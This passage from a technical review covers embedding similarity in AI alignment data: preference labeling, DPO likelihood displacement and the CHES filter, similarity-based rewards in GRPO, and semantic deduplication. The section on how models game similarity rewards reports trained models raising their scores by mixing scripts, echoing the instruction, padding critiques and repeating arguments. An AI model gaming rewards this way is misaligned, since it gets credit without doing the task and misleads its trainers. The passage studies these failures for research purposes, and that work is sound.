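The first repair is to train the encoder on triplets in which the candidate worded more like the original takes the opposite stance. Blair and colleagues prove that if the nuisance term favors the wrong candidate on average, reducing its weight below 1 always lowers the training loss. To get such triplets, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, then had GPT-4o rewrite a sample of the opinions, once with the same stance in new words and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. For sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets and 46 training steps were enough.

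| Encoder | Natural triplets, before and after (%) | Hard triplets, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 → 68.6 | 48.3 → 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 → 63.0 | 26.7 → 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 → 61.1 | 6.3 → 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 8.2 → 27.4 |

BGE-large still gets two thirds of the hard triplets wrong, but its labels now become worthless when 39 percent of the pairs are hard, up from 17 percent. The gains on natural triplets are small and uneven. Sentence-T5-XL improved for 52 percent of participants and got worse for 31 percent. It made no clear progress on the chatbot survey, where its accuracy fell from 69.7 to 65.9 percent with triplets weighted equally and rose from 65.1 to 65.5 percent with participants weighted equally.

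Both the reversed statements and the reworded matches matter. When Blair and colleagues kept the reversed statements but replaced the reworded matches with near-copies of the original, accuracy on natural triplets dropped from 68.5 to 66.8 percent. This fits the suspicion that Ralev and colleagues' encoders lost so much retrieval ability partly because their training examples had no reworded matches. Training for too long is also a risk, because the encoder would eventually give the nuisance term a negative weight and penalize shared wording itself.

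GPT-4o sorted 913 of the errors that remained after training. It attributed 61 percent to surface similarity and 20.5 percent to participants' texts that revealed too little about their views. No encoder can fix the second problem, and the same problem arises in labeling whenever the reference answer is very short. The reference "165 °F" is enough to check a temperature, but it doesn't show whether a reader would prefer the response that explains where to put the thermometer.

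### Learning a projection from votes

The second repair changes how embeddings are compared and leaves the encoder as it is. Blair and colleagues multiply each embedding by a matrix that reduces it to 20 combinations of its coordinates, then measure the squared distance between the results. They fit a separate matrix for each dataset using some participants' votes and test it on other participants.

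With sentence-T5-XL, the projection reached 77.6 percent accuracy on natural triplets and 81.1 percent on hard ones, although its matrix had not been trained on hard triplets. About 50 labeled triplets per topic were enough to beat the retrained encoder on natural data. Applying the projection to the retrained encoder raised accuracy on hard triplets further, to 87.4 percent, with little change on natural ones.

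So the original vectors already contain much of the information about stance, but cosine similarity mixes it with everything else they encode. A more flexible neural network did worse than the matrix, at 73.5 and 66.5 percent, probably because it overfitted.

The drawback for alignment data is that the projection needs human preference labels on the same topic. Fifty labels are easy to collect for one political question, but the prompts in a chat dataset cover thousands of subjects, and it is unknown how well a projection fitted on cooking would work on tax law. A team with enough human labels to fit a projection for every subject may also have enough to train a reward model.

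### Reward models with embeddings as input

A reward model can use embeddings without computing cosine similarity. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a frozen language model, Gemma-2B, to turn each response into a vector of 2,048 numbers, then trained a network with fewer than 600,000 parameters to convert the vector into a score. The network learns from labeled pairs which features of the vector go with better responses, and once trained it can score responses without a reference answer.

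A similarity labeler produces labels from the geometry of the embedding space, so any flaw in that geometry becomes a flaw in the data. The network needs pairs that someone else has already labeled, but it can learn to ignore wording if those labels don't depend on it.

Sun and colleagues compared their small networks with reward models that fine-tune a whole language model. They used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and simulated human annotators with existing reward models. With 10,000 training samples, the small network took 28 seconds to train on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. The small networks matched the fine-tuned models on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, where the larger models gained more from extra and cleaner labels. When the simulated annotators made many mistakes, up to about 45 percent, the small networks did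 as well or better. This makes them a reasonable choice for a team with few or noisy labels, though real annotators' mistakes may follow patterns that the simulation lacks.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use the internal vectors of the language model they are training. They found that in its deeper layers, two responses with the same preference label are on average more similar than two with different labels. Because this is a difference in averages, labeling by similarity could still mislabel many individual responses, and Huang and colleagues don't use similarity as a label. They feed the vectors into the reward model's scoring layers and keep retraining only those layers as the language model changes. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than with the same reinforcement learning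 method without this addition.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is an incomplete test of such models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a single linear layer on frozen vectors makes a strong reward model for images and text, but that higher preference accuracy does not necessarily make it better at picking the best of several responses. The paper recommends testing a reward model on samples from the language model whose responses it will score.

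### Removing pairs that are too similar

Similarity can also help decide whether to train on a pair, however it was labeled. Current pipelines often let a judge choose the better response and then apply simple filters. For its Japanese model, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) requires a minimum gap between the judge's scores and removes near-duplicates by word overlap.

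There is a good reason to remove near-duplicates, and it comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, its loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy of that model from before training, and β controls how strongly the difference affects the loss.

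The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −10 to −12 while that of the rejected one falls from −11 to −20. The gap grows from 1 to 8, so the loss falls, but the model is now less than a seventh as likely to write the chosen response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse.

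In their simplest experiment, they trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training moves the model's output along the difference between the vectors for the two words. The components that the two vectors share largely cancel out, and the remaining direction can point toward a word with the opposite meaning.

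### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of which pairs are likely to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = A · B − ‖A‖²

A = Σₖ h(x, y⁺<k),  B = Σₖ h(x, y⁻<k)

The vector h(x, y<k) is the language model's internal state after it has read the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the response. A and B are the sums of these states for the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. Roughly, ‖A‖² measures how much training on the chosen response raises its probability, and A · B measures how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers that of the chosen response. A higher score therefore means a greater risk of displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can change each internal state freely.

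For A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4. For B = (6, 2), which points in the same direction as A but is twice as long, the score is 20 − 10 = 10. Because the sums grow with the number of tokens, a rejected response can get a high score just because it is long. A normalized version divides each sum by its number of tokens. If the rejected response in the second example has twice as many tokens as the chosen one, its normalized score is 0.

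Razin and colleagues checked the CHES score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the inner product of their final internal states, didn't predict this drop. The paper didn't test the cosine between sentence embeddings, but the inner product also uses one vector per response, so its failure is a reason not to assume that the cosine would work.

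The most serious consequence appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts twice and labeled refusals as preferred. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favor another. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

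Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest normalized scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of adding a loss term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen response. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Discarding at least 85 percent of the data may be acceptable for a narrow goal such as refusing unsafe requests, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether the filter helps with general instruction following, where DPO often works well without one.

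When two responses are near-duplicates with almost the same embedding, both are about equally close to any anchor. A trivial difference in wording can then decide the label, making it little better than a guess. Training on such a pair with DPO may also lower the probability of both responses.

### What later work does with similar pairs

Most later work accepts that such pairs can cause displacement but tries to avoid discarding them. One approach is to change the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reduces the weight of the rejected response, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does so depending on each pair's current probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the combined probability of the two responses from falling.

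Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that a filter also removes useful comparisons. They use ordinary DPO-style training for clear pairs. For pairs whose responses are about equally likely under the model, they try small random changes to the model's weights, check which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and update the weights in that direction. They report better results on models from several families, though their evidence that the method works by reducing displacement is indirect.

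*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, which applies DPO to the clear pairs and then trains the model to reproduce the chosen response from the difficult ones. A pair counts as difficult if the ratings of its two responses differ by less than 0.5. With Llama-3-8B, the method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 percent for plain DPO and 8.9 percent for a method that discards difficult pairs. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it did worse than plain DPO, at 16.6 against 20.4 percent. It was also sensitive to the cutoff, and raising the cutoff to 1 lowered the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 6.5 percent.

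These results are compatible with the CHES filter, because a small gap in ratings doesn't imply similar internal states. Two very different essays can get the same rating, and changing one key number can make a correct answer wrong. For safety data with many pairs of refusals, the filter still has the most direct supporting evidence. For general chat data, training on the chosen response alone looks promising, but only if the label is right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of chosen responses matters more than that of rejected ones. An inverted similarity label marks the worse response as chosen, so the model would learn to reproduce it.

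## Using similarity to a reference answer as a reward

Similarity to a reference answer gives each response its own score, so it can do more than rank two responses. In reward filtering, teams keep the responses that score above a cutoff and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, they use the score itself as the reward, so the size of the differences between scores also matters.

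Suppose the reference answer to the chicken question is "Chicken is safe to eat once the thickest part reaches 165 °F." The table shows four responses a model might write. The cosines are invented for illustration, and the last column is explained below.

| Response | Correct? | Cosine | Kept at a cutoff of 0.8? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken is not safe to eat once the thickest part reaches 165 °F. | No | 0.96 | Yes | +1.36 |
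| Put a thermometer in the thickest part and wait for 165 °F. | Yes | 0.84 | Yes | +0.54 |
| Cook it until the juices run clear. | No | 0.64 | No | −0.82 |
| 165 °F | Yes | 0.60 | No | −1.09 |

A filter with a cutoff of 0.8 keeps one right answer and one that contradicts the reference, and discards the shortest right answer. But a filter runs once on a finished set of responses, so someone can read a sample before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of responses more common.

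### From scores to advantages

Recent experiments with similarity rewards mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far the model may move.

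In the example, the rewards have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.147. The negated copy gets an advantage of (0.96 − 0.76)/0.147 = +1.36, the highest in the group, while the correct answer "165 °F" gets the most negative one. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the word "not" along with the rest of the negated copy.

Wrong answers can also gain from the comparison within the group. If all four responses are wrong, the one closest to the reference still has a positive advantage, whereas an exact check would give all four a reward of 0 and so no advantage. Dividing by σ adds to the problem. Scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34) as scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. A trivial difference in wording between nearly identical responses can therefore count as much as a real difference in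 meaning in another group.

The model writes its answer without access to the reference, so it will rarely produce a near-copy with one word changed to its opposite, though this is more likely when the reference is short or follows a standard phrasing. A more common error is probably that a wrong answer in the expected style scores higher than a right answer in an unusual style.

### Two ways to shape the reward

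To train a model to explain Italian medical school entrance questions, Pappone and colleagues turn the baseline subtraction described earlier into this reward:

R = 4 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, b)]

Here g is the embedding of the generated explanation, t is the embedding of a tutor's explanation, and b is an average embedding from the dataset. The baseline varies between responses; a constant one would have no effect, because GRPO already subtracts the group mean. Subtracting the baseline removes credit for resembling explanations in general, but it does little to penalize a negated copy of the tutor's explanation, because negation barely changes either cosine.

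The factor of 4 would also cancel out if similarity were the only reward, since GRPO divides by σ. It matters here because the total includes other rewards, such as 1 point for an exactly correct final answer. The factor stretches the similarity reward to span roughly 0 to 1, so a correct answer is worth about as much as that whole range.

Adding 1 point for correctness to the raw cosines helps in the chicken example. The advantages become +1.21 for the thermometer answer, +0.71 for "165 °F", −0.62 for the negated copy and −1.29 for the answer about juices. In the entrance exam task, however, the check covers only the final choice, so an explanation with a reversed step can still receive both the correctness and similarity rewards if it ends with the right choice.

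The other formula, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, ignores low scores and rescales the rest. For a cosine s and a threshold τ,

R = 0 if s ≤ τ, otherwise (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

They set τ to roughly the level the model had reached after a short round of supervised training, so that the reward concentrates on improvements beyond that level. With τ = 0.7, the four chicken responses would get rewards of 0.87, 0.47, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1.47, +0.37, −0.92 and −0.92. The negated copy now gets a larger advantage than before, and the correct "165 °F" gets the same penalty as the answer about juices. As with calibration, rescaling can't reverse the order of two responses.

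### Results on exam explanations and Tibetan

Pappone and colleagues ran 1,000 training steps with six responses per prompt. Three language models compared explanations from different versions of the model, without knowing which was which, and the results were converted to Elo ratings. The version trained on embedding similarity scored 1,554, compared with 1,507 for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, and 1,481 for an LLM judge. The 47-point lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to an expected win rate of about 57 percent.

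The similarity reward made no visible difference to correctness. On reasoning questions, accuracy was 58.1 percent with it and 58.0 percent with either alternative. All three versions also rewarded correct final answers, which may account for much of the improvement over the baseline's 46.5 percent. The evidence for the similarity reward therefore comes from language models' judgments of the explanations, which no people rated.

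Zhang and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion parameters to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They compared reinforcement learning with a model that received supervised training on the full dataset, using GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Task | Judge preferred similarity reward (%) | Judge preferred supervised training (%) | Chinese reading score, similarity reward | Chinese reading score, supervised training |
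|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 33.5 | 59.2 | 46.97 | 41.82 |
| Headlines | 51.2 | 35.1 | 45.10 | 44.20 |

The similarity reward did better on headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, and worse on translation, where details matter more. The supervised translation model even had a higher average embedding similarity to the references (0.83) than the model trained on a similarity score (0.72).

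The Chinese reading test measures how much general ability survived training. Models trained with the similarity reward scored higher on it, especially after translation training. But their reinforcement learning stage used a learning rate 40 times lower than the supervised training and made one pass over the data instead of three, so smaller updates could explain part of the difference.

### Word overlap as a reward

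The best argument for simple reference-based rewards comes from a method that doesn't use embeddings at all. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, a measure of word overlap developed for machine translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

The precision pₙ is the share of the response's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, for n from 1 to 4, and the weights wₙ are normally ¼ each. The brevity penalty BP lowers the score of a response shorter than the reference.

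BLEU does no better than cosine similarity on the negated chicken answer. Its precisions for sequences of one to four words are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 7/10, which give a score of 0.79. The thermometer answer shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so it scores close to zero.

Yet BLEU does well on ordinary pairs of chatbot responses, which rarely differ by only a "not". Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous responses, and had several language models write reference answers. With five references, users preferred the response with the higher BLEU score in 74.2 percent of cases. Always choosing the longer response would have matched their preference in 65.1 percent.

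A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7 percent. For one with 27 billion, the paper reports 75.6 percent in its introduction and 77.6 percent in the experiment section, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The second figure is safer to use because it appears alongside the other detailed results. BLEU trails the larger model by 3.4 points using the second figure and by 1.4 using the first, and BLEU's own result has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

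The references have to be good. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72 percent agreement, while one from a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave 60.9 percent, which was worse than choosing by length. On a larger sample sorted by subject, BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent solutions can be written very differently.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts and averaged their scores on four benchmarks, all graded by a language model:

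| Base model | Before training | BLEU reward | 8B reward model | Supervised training, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

The BLEU reward came close to the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly beat it on Llama. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B only to 35.3, so BLEU provided real information. Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing their source. They rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the other in 67.5 and 52.5 percent of cases.

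Supervised training on the same reference answers (last column) did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. This weakens the case for reinforcement learning, but not for using reference answers. A team with good references should try supervised training first, since it needs neither a similarity score nor groups of responses.

Chang and colleagues filtered the prompts by reward, keeping the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, slightly below its starting point. A low BLEU can also mean that the reference is bad or that a good answer uses different words, so a team should read some of the selected prompts before training on them.

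### BERTScore and a trained alternative

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite result with small chat models. Their paper, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared word overlap and BERTScore with PrefBERT, a reward they trained for the purpose.

BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, much like MaxSim, rather than taking the cosine between two sentence embeddings. Evidence about BERTScore therefore applies only indirectly to a labeler that compares one vector per text.

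PrefBERT is a small cross-encoder with 150 million parameters that rates a response against the reference. It was trained on 19,000 examples rated from 1 to 5, so it could learn which differences from a reference make an answer worse.

Li and colleagues trained two models on questions from Reddit and two instruction datasets, then had GPT-4 rate their answers from 1 to 5:

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
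|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Supervised training on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Training with BERTScore as the reward made the smaller model much worse but did much less harm to the larger one. Four of the authors rated answers from the 3B models, and they scored the BERTScore-trained model about the same as the original (3.23 against 3.21) and the PrefBERT-trained model higher, at 3.36. These ratings may be unreliable, because PrefBERT's overall score is lower than its score on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), and an average can't be lower than every number that goes into it.

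Poor references may explain why BLEUBERI and this study disagree. Supervised training on the references also made both models much worse (last row of the table), so many references were probably poorer than what the models could already write. Some were casual Reddit posts, and others came from an older language model. Rewarding closeness to such texts makes a model worse even if the similarity measure works perfectly.

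BERTScore itself did well with better references. When Chang and colleagues used it with five references to train Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts, the model averaged 44.2, the same as with BLEU and five references. The two studies also differ in their starting models and choice of prompts, so reference quality probably isn't the whole explanation. But a team can check reference quality cheaply by having people compare a sample of references with the model's current answers.

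### Comparing questions instead of answers

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a method that can be used when no reference answer is available. A small language model infers from the response which instruction produced it, and the reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the real one.

The method measures this similarity with word-level F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the model guesses "What temperature should chicken be cooked to?" for the chicken question, the guess has 7 words, the actual question has 8, and they share 4, so F1 is 8/15, or about 0.53.

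Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four responses and random guessing scores 25 percent. Averaged over four small Qwen3 models, FLIP scored 37.4 percent with word-level F1 as the similarity measure, 36.1 percent with BERTScore, and 27.7 percent with the cosine between RoBERTa-Large embeddings. They suggest one reason for the low embedding score is that embeddings place different names, such as New York City and Los Angeles, close together, although replacing one with the other changes the request. However, RoBERTa-Large is a general pretrained model, so a current sentence encoder might do better.

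The results leave out two of the benchmark's subsets. The first has one-word answers, which are too short to infer an instruction from. The second tests safety, where the right response is often a refusal. A response that follows a dangerous instruction closely would make that instruction easy to guess, so FLIP would reward the wrong behavior.

On the remaining subsets, FLIP was far better at spotting responses that stray from the request than at spotting errors. Across 13 small models, it averaged 59.6 percent on the subset about staying on topic, but 27.9 percent on factuality and 27.2 percent on mathematics. The chicken question shows why, since a response that gives 145 °F leads to the same guessed question as one that gives 165 °F.

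FLIP can still help in training. GRPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model inferred the instructions, and to 63.5 when the same small model was used as a judge instead.

### How models game similarity rewards

A model trained on a reward will exploit any easy way to raise it. In the Tibetan experiments, the encoder was multilingual, so a response that mixed Tibetan and Chinese could still score well. Without a further check, the model often wrote such mixtures. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a separate reward based on a rule that detects mixed scripts.

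FLIP has a different weakness, which is that a response can make the instruction easy to guess by repeating it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into bad responses. FLIP lost accuracy but remained more accurate than the judge methods were under the attacks tested on them. Exact repetition, at least, is easy to detect.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two responses and name the better one. Part of the reward was the critique's similarity to one written by a human. An external language model measured this similarity by comparing the arguments in the two critiques, without using embeddings. When the reward used recall, the share of the human's arguments that the model also made, the model learned to write far too many arguments.

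F1 reduces the reward for that strategy. If a human gives three arguments and the model lists twelve that include all three, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. In longer runs, however, the model exploited another weakness by repeating the same arguments. The researchers responded by instructing the external model to check for repetition first.

They also paid the similarity reward only when the model had named the right response and F1 exceeded 0.5. This rule helped a little. Accuracy over seven benchmarks averaged 63.4 percent with it, 62.8 percent when similarity counted regardless of the verdict, and 61.6 percent without any similarity reward. (The paper prints 64.8 percent for the first figure, but its seven listed scores average 63.4.)

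Some designs try to prevent gaming from the start. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents on household tasks and online shopping, where an attempt can fail after many useful steps. A cross-encoder compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of a successful attempt at the same task, and matching steps earn partial credit.

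Each step of the successful attempt can give credit only once, and only in forward order, so an agent can't collect more by repeating an easy step. The credit never turns a failed attempt into a success. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 93.7 percent of the household tasks and 74.8 percent of the shopping tasks. The published rates for the same method without this credit are 86.7 and 65.0 percent. The reference is reliable here because the environment confirmed that the attempt succeeded.

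### When a similarity reward is defensible

The evidence best supports using similarity rewards for style and coverage, when the references are better than what the model already writes and something else checks correctness. Explanations of exam questions meet these conditions if there is an answer key for the final answers. The correctness reward should be worth at least as much as the full range of the similarity reward, because otherwise a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one by being better worded.

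For open-ended tasks without an answer key, such as writing headlines, similarity may still be useful if no single detail decides whether a response is acceptable. Using several references makes the score less dependent on one writer's wording. The references should be about as long as the desired responses. When Chang and colleagues used references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 34.3 to 34.6. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training.

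Similarity works poorly as the only reward for mathematics, dosages, safety instructions and other tasks where one number or negation determines whether an answer is correct. Even for suitable tasks, a team should evaluate the trained model with something other than the encoder that supplied the reward, and compare it with a model given supervised training on the same references.

Before training, a team can run a small test to see whether the reward is safe enough to try. The current model writes groups of responses to a few hundred prompts, people mark each response right or wrong, and the team computes each response's advantage from the similarity scores in its group. The share of wrong responses with a positive advantage shows how often the first updates would reinforce an error. The team should repeat the test during training, because the model's responses will shift toward whatever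 earns a high score.

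## Removing duplicates from training data by similarity

Wrongly labeling an example as a duplicate deletes it, which makes the error much harder to find than a wrong preference label or reward, where the example stays in the dataset and someone may still notice the mistake. Semantic deduplication, which removes texts that are close in meaning, comes from training on web data, where a few wrong deletions among billions of items hardly matter. Alignment datasets are far smaller, and some of their most useful examples look like duplicates.

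### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the procedure that many current tools follow:

1. Embed every item. They used CLIP for images and a small language model, OPT, for text.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k cluster centers.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster, and count a pair as duplicates if it is at least 1 − ε.
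4. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the cluster center and delete the others.

Clustering makes the method practical. Comparing every pair among 440 million images would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, but comparing images only within their own cluster would take about 4 × 10¹², given 50,000 clusters of equal size. This misses duplicates that fall in different clusters. NVIDIA documents the same steps for its own data curation software.

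On those 440 million images, a cutoff of 0.93 removed 37 percent of the data without hurting the accuracy of a model trained on the rest. A cutoff of about 0.88 removed half the data and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The gains were smaller on C4, a collection of web text, where training for longer on the reduced data matched the original model with 10 to 15 percent less computation.

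Abbas and colleagues chose the cutoff ε by hand to reach a desired dataset size, trying values on a tenth of the clusters. They did not base it on a measured rate of wrong deletions. Even at strict cutoffs, the method removed C4 texts built from a template in which only a name or a place differed. Such repetition is mostly harmless in web text, but in a set of cooking questions, replacing "chicken" with "beef" changes the right answer.

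The rule for forming groups also affects which items are deleted. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.96, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.95, a program that groups items connected by a chain of similar pairs puts all three in one group and keeps one. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which describes a dataset of safety-related images, uses this rule and keeps the highest-quality image in each group. A greedy program goes through the list in order and deletes any item too similar to one it has already kept. If it starts with A, it deletes B and keeps C, but if it starts with B, it deletes both A and C.

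### Exact hashes, MinHash and embeddings

Two methods that need less compute than comparing embeddings usually run first. Exact hashing turns each text into a short code, and identical texts get identical codes. MinHash finds texts that share most of their short character or word sequences. It gives every sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps the smallest one for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index, so the fraction of matches over many random numberings estimates that index.

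To avoid comparing every pair, programs split these smallest numbers into b bands of r numbers each and compare only texts that agree on a whole band. The chance that a pair gets compared is

P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

When MinHash is combined with locality-sensitive hashing, using 20 bands of 5 hash values, two documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 have a 99.96 percent chance of being flagged as possible duplicates. At a similarity of 0.4, the chance is 19 percent. *SEDD* (2025) calls this combination a standard approach to near-duplicates.

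The table shows what each method would probably do with four variants of "What internal temperature makes chicken safe to eat?"

| Variant | Exact hash | MinHash | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different capitals and spacing | Match, if the program normalizes the text first | Match, with the same normalization | Match |
| "Please" added at the end | No match | Usually a match | Match |
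| "How hot does the inside of chicken have to get before I can eat it?" | No match | No match | Often a match |
| "Turkey" instead of "chicken" | No match | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the cutoff |

Of the three methods, only embeddings can find the full restatement. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the methods that use less computation miss in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the Olmo 3 training data for texts equivalent to problems from CodeForces and MBPP, two sets of programming test problems, and ran common filters on the pairs they confirmed. MinHash combined with a search for shared 13-word sequences removed 0.09 percent of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together, including several used for well-known language models, removed 10.9 percent and 0.6 percent. Because every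 pair came from an embedding search, the test can't show which duplicates embeddings miss.

The web-text pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes texts with shared word sequences, then clusters the rest by meaning. The paper describes a fixed cosine cutoff, such as 0.95, as typical of existing tools. Because a hard cutoff deleted too much, the pipeline instead uses a weighted vote for pairs with similarity between 0.90 and 1.00.

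### Published cutoffs and the reasons for them

Cutoffs in other 2026 pipelines vary widely. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) filters factual claims for training a fact-checking model. *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters prompts for an image generator, and *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) filters new versions of school mathematics problems. The table also includes the safety images described above and an example setting from the data toolkit CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

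| Items | Source of the vectors | Cosine cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | text-embedding-3-large | 0.70 |
| Image prompts | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics problems | Word counts, no encoder | 0.85 |
| CuratorKIT example | Not specified | 0.92 |
| Safety images | CLIP | 0.95 |

Roy Dipta and colleagues give a weak reason for the 0.70 threshold. They say that they follow recent work on language model data and cite two publications, the same two they cite for MinHash, which they also run at 0.7. Abbas and colleagues describe one of these, by Lee and others, as a method that estimates overlap in word sequences. A Jaccard index of 0.70, which measures such overlap, has no fixed relation to a cosine similarity of 0.70. The threshold is also risky for this dataset because every claim is labeled as supported or refuted. A claim and its negation can easily score above 0.70, and the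 filter keeps whichever comes first, regardless of label.

Ma and colleagues give a better reason for using embeddings, but not for their cutoff. Their language model wrote many prompts with the same sentence structure but different key details, and they worried that MinHash would delete them for their shared wording. But their encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, chose the right rewording only 1.9 percent of the time in the SemAntoNeg test, so it may well lead to the same wrong deletions. The filter cut 44.8 million prompts to 5.56 million. They plot the distribution of similarities in a random subset, but the plot can't show which pairs above 0.80 are redundant. Wrongly deleting image prompts probably only reduces variety somewhat.

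The 0.85 threshold for mathematics problems shouldn't guide an embedding filter, because Singh and colleagues compute the cosine between vectors of word counts, which measures shared vocabulary. They also use it to discard generated test questions that are too close to the original or to each other, not to clean training data. The measure suits that purpose, since they want versions with visibly different wording.

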